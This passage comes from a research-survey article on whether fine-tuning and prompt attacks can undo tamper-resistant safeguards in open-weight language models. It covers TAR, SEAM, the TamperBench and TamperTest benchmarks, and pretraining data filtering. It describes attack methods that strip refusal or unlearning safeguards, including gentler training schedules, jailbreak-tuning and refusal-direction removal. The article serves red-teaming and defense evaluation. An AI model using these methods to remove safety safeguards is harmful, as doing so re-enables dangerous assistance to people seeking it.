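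A second TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it was much less useful. It solved 4.8% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It also complied more often with harmful requests outside biology, 18.8% of the time instead of 4.3% on one test. Tamirisa and colleagues had relied mainly on multiple-choice questions to measure how much their biology safeguard reduced the model's usefulness. A model can do fairly well on such questions while writing nonsense.

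### Why small changes overturned the result

To find out how TAR works, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's prediction error at each step. In the attacks that failed, the error rose sharply within the first few steps because the calculated weight updates were so large. They suspect that these updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. With the gentler start, the early updates stay small and the error falls smoothly toward zero. The defense apparently depended on the attack going wrong in its first steps, which is close to the flaw that Tamirisa and colleagues had designed their entropy measure to avoid.

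This explains why details as minor as the order of the examples mattered. Changing the order could hardly have brought back biology knowledge that was missing. But if the knowledge is still there and the defense only makes training unstable, anything that steadies the training can defeat the defense, including luck. People who train language models routinely steady unstable runs, so a competent attacker may well try it.

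Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to the published paper that contaminated data had made the first model sensitive to the chat format. The instruction-following text they had used to preserve ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the biology material the model was supposed to lose. They had announced the problem and released the second model on 14 October 2024 in their code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024). They also confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. A Hugging Face component had silently replaced their random seeds (the numbers that determine the shuffling) with a default, so they had tested the defense only on data orders already used in training.

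TAR's developers maintain that resistance is consistent across data orders for the first 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, and they limited the claim in the published paper accordingly. Qi and colleagues' retest doesn't refute this narrower claim, because its attacks ran for 1,000 steps, but the claim that TAR resists fine-tuning for thousands of steps failed. The published results include exceptions even within 500 steps, where LoRA reached 68%. They are also averages over three runs with different seeds, so they again don't show the worst run. TAR still did better than the other unlearning methods under most of the attacks its developers tried, and it was the hardest to undo in the comparison by Che and colleagues.

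### The same pattern in older defenses

The same thing has happened in image recognition, where researchers study adversarial examples, pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a model misclassify them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes the record. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defenses that ICLR had accepted that year. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more, all published at leading conferences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

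The seven defenses of 2018 had passed their developers' tests for a reason similar to TAR's. Standard attacks on image models use the gradient, a calculation that shows in which direction to change each pixel. These defenses made the gradient useless, so the attacks failed even though the models were not robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways to restore or replace the missing signal, which allowed attacks to find adversarial examples. TAR likewise interferes with the attacker's training procedure but leaves much of the underlying ability intact.

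By 2020 researchers knew about this, and those who proposed the thirteen defenses had tried to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues found these attempts incomplete. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to be tuned by hand to a particular defense. A standard list of attacks, however long, therefore cannot replace people who try to understand the particular model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports a similar result for language models, where stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

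One defense, adversarial training, has held up for years. It trains a model on attacked images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. TAR takes its central idea from this method and seems to have inherited its drawbacks, namely the lost general ability and the weakness against LoRA. TAR's task is also harder, because the attacker of an image model may change a picture only slightly, while someone with a language model's weights can change all of them by any amount. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that defenses trained into a model before release may share limits against adaptive attacks.

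### Attacks that need no training

Two studies in 2026 tested whether an attacker has to fine-tune at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, by Kuo, Smith and Yadav, used three public sets of harmful requests to test the refusal version of TAR and a defense called SEAM. SEAM links harmful and ordinary abilities so that harmful fine-tuning damages the whole model. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer before and after the stronger of two simple attacks.

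| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection. The attack also left the SEAM model largely intact, with general knowledge falling only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

The figures for TAR are less certain than they look. Another table in the same paper gives 68% and 77% for TAR on AdvBench and HarmBench, supposedly from the same attack. In a comparison on BeaverTails, with a different model as judge, the model defended with TAR gave harmful answers 83% of the time after the attack, compared with 99% for the undefended model. These results show that the attack works against TAR, but they give little indication of how well.

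Two features of the experiment favor the attacker. First, a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded on it, although ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. Second, the researchers trained TAR themselves, using simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, while the original used 64. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that longer simulated attacks make TAR more resistant to fine-tuning, so a version trained with 64 steps might have resisted the attack better.

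*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reached a similar conclusion with three other models. One was a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and another had received safety training from pretraining onward. Harmful responses rose substantially under two families of attack that involve no training.

These results don't contradict Tamirisa and colleagues' claims about TAR, which excluded jailbreaks and covered only fine-tuning. But someone who wants a harmful answer will try the easier attack first, and if it works, the number of fine-tuning steps the safeguard can withstand doesn't matter. Kuo, Smith and Yadav propose extra training against the stronger attack. Added to TAR, it lowered the success rate on BeaverTails from 83% to 67%, so most attempts still succeeded.

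### What an adaptive red team needs

A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The cases above suggest what a red team needs before its failure to break a safeguard can count as evidence.

The testing team should know everything about the defense. Qi and colleagues needed the weights and the attack code to study how TAR made attacks fail, which is how they found the gentler start. A developer can also hand over the training data, the list of simulated attacks and the records of attacks that broke earlier versions. A real attacker may not have all of this, but they have unlimited time after release and can read anything published about the method. A test that assumes an ignorant attacker would therefore soon be out of date.

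The team also needs to be free to choose its own attacks. If the developer supplies the list, the test can only confirm what the developer already suspected. The team should be able to change the data, the training code, the schedule and the way it questions the model. It should also be able to try attacks that the claim excludes, because anyone deciding whether to release the model would want to know about those too.

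Each promising attack then has to run many times. Suppose that a single run succeeds with probability *p* and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 40% of the time can still fail five times in a row. Testers can rule out a given success rate *p* with 95% confidence only if the probability of *n* straight failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is below 0.05. Five failures therefore exclude only success rates above 45%, and 50 failures exclude only those above about 6%. At a 6% success rate, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this attacker's overall chance is at most 5%, the developer would need about 2,900 failures in a row. Few developers could run that many tests, so testers should report the best run and the spread of the results, and put most of their effort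 into making the attack more reliable.

A control attack shows whether the attack works at all. For a refusal safeguard, testers run the same attack on a copy of the model without the special defense, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2-7B-Chat. For a knowledge safeguard, the undefended model can already answer the questions, so a copy with ordinary unlearning is a better control. A successful control doesn't show that the attack is sufficient, as results in the TAR paper illustrate. Two of its 26 attacks, which used an older training algorithm, raised a model unlearned with RMU to 70% on WMDP-Bio but left one unlearned with another method, LLMU, at 27% and 30%. The other 24 attacks raised the LLMU model to between 55% and 72%. A tester who had tried only the first two would have declared LLMU robust, even though the control had succeeded.

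Someone on the team should gain from breaking the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues kept adding attacks that defeated intermediate versions of TAR, which is more than many developers do. But a team that wants to publish a defense or release a model has an incentive to stop testing once the attacks it knows about fail, and to treat an attack's strange failure as good news. A developer could instead pay outside testers for each break, paying more for attacks that need fewer resources. This argument is based on incentives, and neither the TAR nor the RepNoise case tests it directly, but it is consistent with the fact that people with no stake in either defense found the decisive flaws.

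Finally, the team should write down a rule for when to stop before the first attack. After a first break, it is worth continuing to find the smallest budget that is enough to break the safeguard. Without a break, the testers should spend the whole budget named in the claim, and go on to new designs until several in a row bring no improvement. The budget should be fixed beforehand because it is tempting to change it later, and a limit chosen after seeing where a defense fails will always make that defense look successful. The limit for TAR, for example, went from as many as 5,000 steps to 500 after the variation at 1,000 steps came to light, though it was right to narrow the claim.

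### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows that one procedure, with particular data and settings, did not restore the ability in the testers' runs. How strong this evidence is about other attacks depends on why the attack failed. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept the biology score low, the attacked model also did badly on general questions. These attacks failed under the utility rule because they left the attacker with a damaged model. But the damage came from training that went wrong, which a more careful attacker may be able to fix.

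The model's prediction error on the attacker's training text helps to tell the cases apart. If the error stays high, the attack failed to teach the model even that text, and the result reflects the training run more than the model's knowledge. If the error falls as far as it does in the control and the model still can't answer questions that the text didn't cover, the failure is much better evidence that the knowledge is hard to recover. Developers can usually report this error without extra experiments, because the training software records it at every step.

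## Benchmarks that run many attacks on many models

Even a careful test of one defense doesn't show whether it is better than another. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a defense called PATCHER and compares it with older ones on a small Qwen model. After one fine-tuning attack, the model gave harmful answers to 56.0% of the test requests with only ordinary safety training, 91.2% with TAR and 18.2% with PATCHER. By these figures, TAR is worse than ordinary safety training alone. Other tests find that TAR lowers harm, but they use different models, attack data, training code and graders, any of which could explain the disagreement. A shared benchmark keeps these the same for every defense, and the people who built the defense don't choose the attacks.

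### How TamperBench tests a model

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses. Three of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful answers. One of these changes all the weights, one uses LoRA, and one uses a French translation of the data. Another three, known as jailbreak-tuning, train the model to answer harmful requests worded in a particular way. Two fine-tune it on harmless book text, as an honest customer might. The ninth optimizes the model's numerical input without changing the weights.

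An attack's settings can decide whether it works, as they did with TAR, so Hossain and colleagues make 40 attempts for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack. A search program chooses the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the conversation format and a few other settings for each attempt, based on the results of earlier ones. With eight fine-tuning attacks and 21 models, there are 6,720 runs. They run the ninth attack with fixed settings because each run takes seven to eight times as much computing. The search doesn't vary the gradual start that Qi and colleagues used against TAR, so it may miss the best attack.

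To measure harm, TamperBench uses StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote and collected 313 harmful requests in six categories, such as violence and disinformation, and devised a way to grade the answers. A language model decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

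(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75.

Older graders often counted any answer that didn't refuse as a success, which rewards attacks that produce nonsense. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) rated one such attack 96.0% successful by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. Souly and colleagues compared their grader, StrongREJECT, with human ratings of 1,361 answers and found an average difference of 0.077, compared with 0.580 for a search for refusal phrases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later ranked StrongREJECT second of six graders. It agreed with human labels on 89.5% of answers in one dataset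 and 93.0% in another.

Hossain and colleagues apply their 10% limit on lost ability to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, and compare each model's score with its earlier one. Among the attempts that stay within the limit, they report the one with the highest harm score. Without the limit, the search in one case chose an attack that lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score by about 41 percentage points.

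The rule is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues, to save computing, measure general ability on only 140 questions. An undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 0.45, or 63 correct answers, and an attack still counts if the model then answers up to about six fewer correctly. The random error of a score on 140 questions is about four percentage points, nearly as large as the permitted loss. Whether a borderline attack counts can therefore depend on chance, although using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error somewhat.

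### What happened to the models and the defenses

At least one attack on each of the 21 models produced a harm score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most effective attack. Even fine-tuning on harmless text tended to raise the harm score.

TAR reduced harm in many of the attacks. The average harm score after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended Llama, as graded by a small model that Souly and colleagues released alongside the original grader. But the most effective attack still raised the TAR model's score above 0.74. TAR also made the model much less capable even before any attack. The TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, although Tamirisa and colleagues claim in their abstract that TAR preserves benign capabilities. Part of the loss came from answer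 format, because the model failed to give an answer letter in 22% of its replies. But when Hossain and colleagues had another model grade the replies more leniently, the score rose only to 0.24.

The utility rule compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so it doesn't penalize a defense for ability the defense itself destroyed. An attacked TAR model passes with a score of about 0.16, when guessing would score 0.10. A benchmark also has to report the score before the attack, or a defense could look good by making the model too weak to be worth attacking.

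Most researchers publish a defense for one or two models. Hossain and colleagues wrote or adapted code for seven defenses so that researchers could apply them to other models, and they checked each version with a small experiment.

| Defense | Idea | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Limit what one step of harmful training can teach | Harm score after LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
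| CRL | Make the model represent harmful requests alike, so it can't answer them in detail | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrite training text to be more predictable | Harm score after LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| RSN-Tune | Retrain only the neurons tied to safety | No benefit found, even with the original code |
| SDD | Teach irrelevant answers, so that harmful training damages the model | Resisted training on 10 examples; ability fell with 50 or 100 |
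| T-Vaccine | Add disturbances to selected layers during safety training | Harmful answers after attack: 7% (15% in the original paper) |
| TAR | Train against simulated attacks | Average harm score fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |

The checks used different models and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses. They mainly show whether the code does what its inventors described. Two of the defenses did serious damage that these checks didn't measure. CTRL and T-Vaccine each lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from about 0.4 to about 0.08, which is worse than random guessing. For CTRL, the training data seems to be the cause, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage.

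The toolkit also contains a second version of TAR, taken from the T-Vaccine code. Its simulated attacker takes one training step instead of the original's 64. Two studies that report results for "TAR" may therefore have tested quite different defenses.

### The same defense against a weak and a strong attack

Hossain and colleagues also showed experimentally how much a result depends on the attack budget. They weakened the attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its training examples harmful, then found the attack settings that worked best against an undefended model. Next, they tuned two defenses, Booster and the one-step version of TAR, to withstand that attack. Each defense got 30 tuning attempts, much as each attack does in the main benchmark.

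A defense tuned in this way looks strong against the weak attack and fails against the full one. The difference in budget is larger than the step counts suggest. With the benchmark's usual 16 examples per step, 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. The full attack uses only harmful examples and can run for 1,024 steps, so the model may process a harmful example more than 16,000 times, or about 800 times as often. (There are 1,350 different examples, so it would see each one about twelve times.)

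The developer of such a defense could truthfully write that it "resists fine-tuning on harmful data". That claim might be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, because an attacker there has to hide the harmful examples among harmless ones and the company can limit the length of training. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces neither limit. If the developer also stated the 64 steps and the 2%, readers could see that the result is almost no evidence of how the defense would hold up after a public release.

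TamperBench's history seems to show the same effect. An earlier version used weaker attacks, with 2% harmful data for jailbreak-tuning and 64 harmful examples for the LoRA attack. In that version, a defense called Triplet, which uses the CRL method, lowered the average harm score from malicious attacks by 0.25. In an abstract for ICLR 2026, Hossain and colleagues described Triplet as often the most robust defense. With the stronger attacks, the average was 0.70 for CRL and 0.76 without a defense, a difference of only 0.06. The two versions may use different graders, which would account for some of the change. Triplet's advantage was already doubtful in the earlier version, though, because it lowered the worst-case score by only 0.01.

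A benchmark can reasonably let defenders tune their settings too, as long as each gets the same tuning budget. *INSEP* (2026) gives each of five defenses 100 attempts at finding good settings. The final comparison then needs attacks that were not used in the tuning.

### Following the whole attack with TamperTest

TamperBench scores an attack by the model it produces. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also ask how quickly the model gives way. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it at the start and after every 100 steps. Their safety score *S* is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, so this benchmark measures biology knowledge and not refusal. The capability score *C* is the average accuracy on three general tests. At step *t* they multiply the two, and then take the area under the resulting curve:

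TRI = (1/*T*) ∫ *S(t)* · *C(t)* d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *T*.

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and *T* is the length of the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed write the formula without the factor 1/*T*, but their published values are all well below 1, so they evidently divide by *T*. Because of the multiplication, a model scores high only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

Three imaginary models each have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Models A and B start with a safety score of 0.75, which corresponds to guessing on the biology questions, and end at 0.35. Model A's score holds until step 400, but B's has dropped by step 100. Model C has no safeguard, and its score stays at 0.39. The table shows *S* · *C* at each test.

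| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.426 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.234 |
| Model C | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

We find the area by averaging the values at the two ends of each 100-step interval, then averaging the five results. For A, four intervals give 0.45 and the last gives (0.45 + 0.21)/2 = 0.33, so the TRI is (4 × 0.45 + 0.33)/5 = 0.426. Testing only before and after the attack would have given A and B the same score, but the TRI correctly separates them.

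But B and C have the same TRI, although B has a safeguard that fails quickly and C has none. A model gets a higher TRI if it is better at general questions than at biology, whether or not training changes it. This may be why Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first among the eleven models tested, even though it has no special tamper defense. It scored 0.358, an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and a Llama defended with TAR came last with 0.145 (the text of the paper gives 0.161).

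Another problem is that the formula counts failures to answer in the required form as safety. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability over the attack. That safety score means the model answered only 8.3% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. It was probably failing to answer in the required form, as Hossain and colleagues saw on MMLU-Pro. The low capability score does reduce the product of the two scores.

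An area also averages over time, but an attacker can save the model every few steps and keep the most useful copy. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recover for a while during an attack. Such a recovery raises the TRI but doesn't protect against an attacker who has already saved an earlier copy. For a release decision, the first step at which the model is both dangerous and capable matters more than the area. Tests 100 steps apart can locate that step only roughly, and unlearning often fails long before step 100.

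TamperTest doesn't search over attack settings either. It uses one learning rate and averages over four attack datasets. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the number of examples per step for one model, the TRI changed only from 0.314 to 0.292. This check is narrow and doesn't cover the kind of changes that broke TAR in the retest by Qi and colleagues.

### Limits of the benchmarks

Both benchmarks rely mostly on small models. TamperBench's main comparison covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, and its final version adds the first tests at 32 and 70 billion. Small models can look resistant because they are less capable. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion version. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the small one wrote less specific and less convincing answers. A low harm score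 on a small model is therefore weak evidence that the same defense would protect a larger one.

TamperBench tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests but doesn't measure its knowledge, and Hossain and colleagues didn't test any models trained on filtered data. TamperTest measures knowledge, but it uses only 100 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, and that format has the weaknesses already described.

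A high StrongREJECT score doesn't mean that a model could help someone cause a disaster. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that researchers could publish the answers safely. None of their six categories is specifically about biological or chemical weapons. The grader rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it would work, and the score depends on which grader is used: the 8-billion Qwen3 base model scored 0.84 with the original grader and 0.72 with the small one. Hossain and colleagues compared changes in the score with changes on a test of willingness to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and found a correlation of 0.66 across 48 pairs of model and attack. The score is thus a useful but imperfect sign of whether the safeguard has gone, and how much danger follows depends on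 what the model knows.

Even nine well-tuned attacks don't cover everything an attacker could try. When Hossain and colleagues raised the number of harmful examples in a LoRA attack from 64 to 3,000, the best harm scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70, so an attacker who uses more than the benchmark's 1,350 examples might do more harm than the benchmark shows. The nine also don't include removing the refusal pattern from the weights, which *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found effective against TAR and SEAM. And because the attacks are public, a developer can fit a defense to those nine, either on purpose or by keeping whichever version scores best. A good score could then come from that fitting, as with the attacks added to TAR's training. Benchmark organizers could guard against this by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them regularly.

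## Experiments with dangerous material filtered from training data

Unlearning, RepNoise and TAR all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, so when an attack fails, testers usually have no copy that never learned it to compare the result with. Data filtering makes that comparison possible. A developer trains two models from scratch with the same design, settings and amount of text, but leaves the dangerous material out of one. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical for large models, but several groups have since done it with small and medium-sized ones.

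The filtered model shows how fast a model relearns when it lacks most of the knowledge. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data shows what full recovery would look like, so testers can calculate how much of the gap between the two an attack has closed. Without this second model, a low score might only mean that the filtered model is weak. Developers who only report that they filtered their data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, don't provide this comparison. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found no model provider that had described its filtering method, the amount of data removed and the measured effect.

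### The Deep Ignorance models

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to remove the biology that WMDP-Bio tests, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 relevant papers, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.
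2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data.

The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, which contained more instructional and specialist text. The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist and drops every flagged document in both phases, about 8% of the documents in the first and 9% in the second. The "weak filter" does the same in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removes 5% of the documents. The names are a little misleading, since both models saw the same filtered text for the first 500 billion tokens.

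| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options judged separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The multiple-choice column leaves out the 405 guessable questions. For the middle column, the testers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. Guessing yields 25% on both. The filtered models are therefore close to chance only when answers are scored separately. On ordinary multiple choice, they keep about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Two other combinations of the filters gave similar scores, so the drop is unlikely to be due to luck in a single training run.

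The filtered and unfiltered models differ by only 8 to 12 points because the unfiltered model is weak too. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70%. The experiment therefore can't show how filtering would affect knowledge that only a better model learns.

### How much ability returned

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology papers from the WMDP forget set. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. These papers are excellent material for an attacker because they include the sources of the test questions. But the filter's blocklist came from the same collection, so the filter was also unusually well matched to the test.

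O'Brien and colleagues report that all the models improved during the attack, but at the end the filtered ones were still noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered model. The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so that figure is a lower bound on what full recovery would have taken. Later papers have been less clear about this. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, write that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, as if the filtered model had caught up.

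The filtered models did learn something from the attack. O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it stays below the unfiltered one after the attack. This standard is lenient because a model that had closed 90% of the gap would still pass. Under the halfway mark used in the worked example above, the strong-filter model would fail once it reached about 30% on the version with separate options. The attack could also have been stronger. It consisted of four runs, two of them with LoRA, all at the same learning rate. The published curves show the average of these runs, not the most harmful one.

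Still, filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking, a post-training defense that trains a model so that its activations on dangerous text no longer resemble the original ones. Che and colleagues had tested this defense under the name representation rerouting. O'Brien and colleagues gave the same attack to an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, and a small amount of fine-tuning returned it to the unfiltered level. When they fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, circuit breaking again failed quickly, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

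The Wikipedia result is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because harmless text brought hidden knowledge back in the RMU, TAR and RepNoise models. It is less certain that missing knowledge also explains the slow relearning. When Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the released models' weights without changing their outputs, the filtered model's advantage disappeared or reversed.

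O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering but failed. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content and added the false versions to the final phase of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The models relearned slightly more slowly under attack, but the false papers often raised their WMDP-Bio scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology text made the models better at guessing the answers.

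### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. This is the easiest case for an attacker, since the prompt contains one short text with the answer in it. Someone who has to find the right papers and combine them would get less help.

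Circuit breaking initially covers this gap. Models with circuit breaking answered poorly even when the prompt contained the answer, and adding it to a filtered model also made the model more resistant to prompts containing sample questions and to attacks on the activations. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied, and anyone with the weights can do both.

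O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the text could also read it. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but weaker for models that can search for documents themselves, work through many of them and carry out long tasks with what they find. For hosted models, the ability to use retrieved text is useful, since a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

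### Filtering words, isolating knowledge and training against it

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) therefore tested filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them; in the other, a blank marker replaced them.

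Replacing the tokens made the largest model so bad at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both figures describe the models before any attack and greatly overstate their resistance. To bring medical text prediction back to the unfiltered level, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens with the blanked-out version as with an RMU model, three times as many with the other token-based version, and 1.5 times as many with document filtering.

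Token filtering also worked better with refusal training than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions but answer others. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A developer who combines filtering with refusal training has to check that they don't interfere with each other.

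Any filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) describes selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method meant to tolerate them. SGTM keeps the dangerous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of weights. Text labeled as dangerous changes only those weights, which are switched off while the model trains on text labeled as safe. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabeled text can change all the weights, but in practice dangerous text that the labels missed mostly changes the reserved ones.

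Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking (SGTM) by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with 20% of the Spanish text left unlabeled. The model learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would from one million. They then used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost knowledge, the same as after strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The attacker needed 85 million tokens when only biology articles had been filtered out, and 13 million when biology had been removed with RMU, an unlearning method. SGTM was no harder to undo than strict filtering, but it preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects and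 slowed training by about 5%.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. At 1.03 billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. General text prediction hardly suffered, although the model lost some biology knowledge. The attacker still defeated every method they tested, including their own, within the attack budget.

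| Experiment | Model size | Subject removed | Fine-tuning text needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to bioweapons | Filtering: more than 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Document filtering: 1.5 times as much as RMU; token removal: 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | RMU: 13 million; filtering: 85 to 92 million; SGTM: 92 million |
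| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Document filtering: 0.10 million; RMU added to it: 0.15 million; token filtering: 0.23 million; DETER: 2.09 million |

The results for document filtering range from 0.10 million tokens to more than 305 million, too wide a range for differences in the filters to explain. Much of the variation probably comes from the criterion for a successful attack. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, counted an attack as successful once the attacked model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned on such papers. But 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The filtered model was probably adapting to the style of the papers, which the unfiltered model had no chance to do. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. At the end of a longer attack,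 well after both models had met the criterion, their suppressed model was still worse at medical exam questions than their filtered one.

A fairer test would fine-tune both twins on the same text before comparing them, or use exam scores, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Shilov and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using Wikipedia throughout. In their experiment, recovery took about two thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data contained, so the attacker came close to teaching the subject again. The figures from DETER and token filtering are useful for ranking methods within each experiment, but they are weak evidence of what it would take to restore real expertise.

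### Does resistance grow with model size?

The experimental results seem to conflict on how model size affects resistance to fine-tuning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that, among filtered models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger ones resisted adversarial fine-tuning more strongly. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training.

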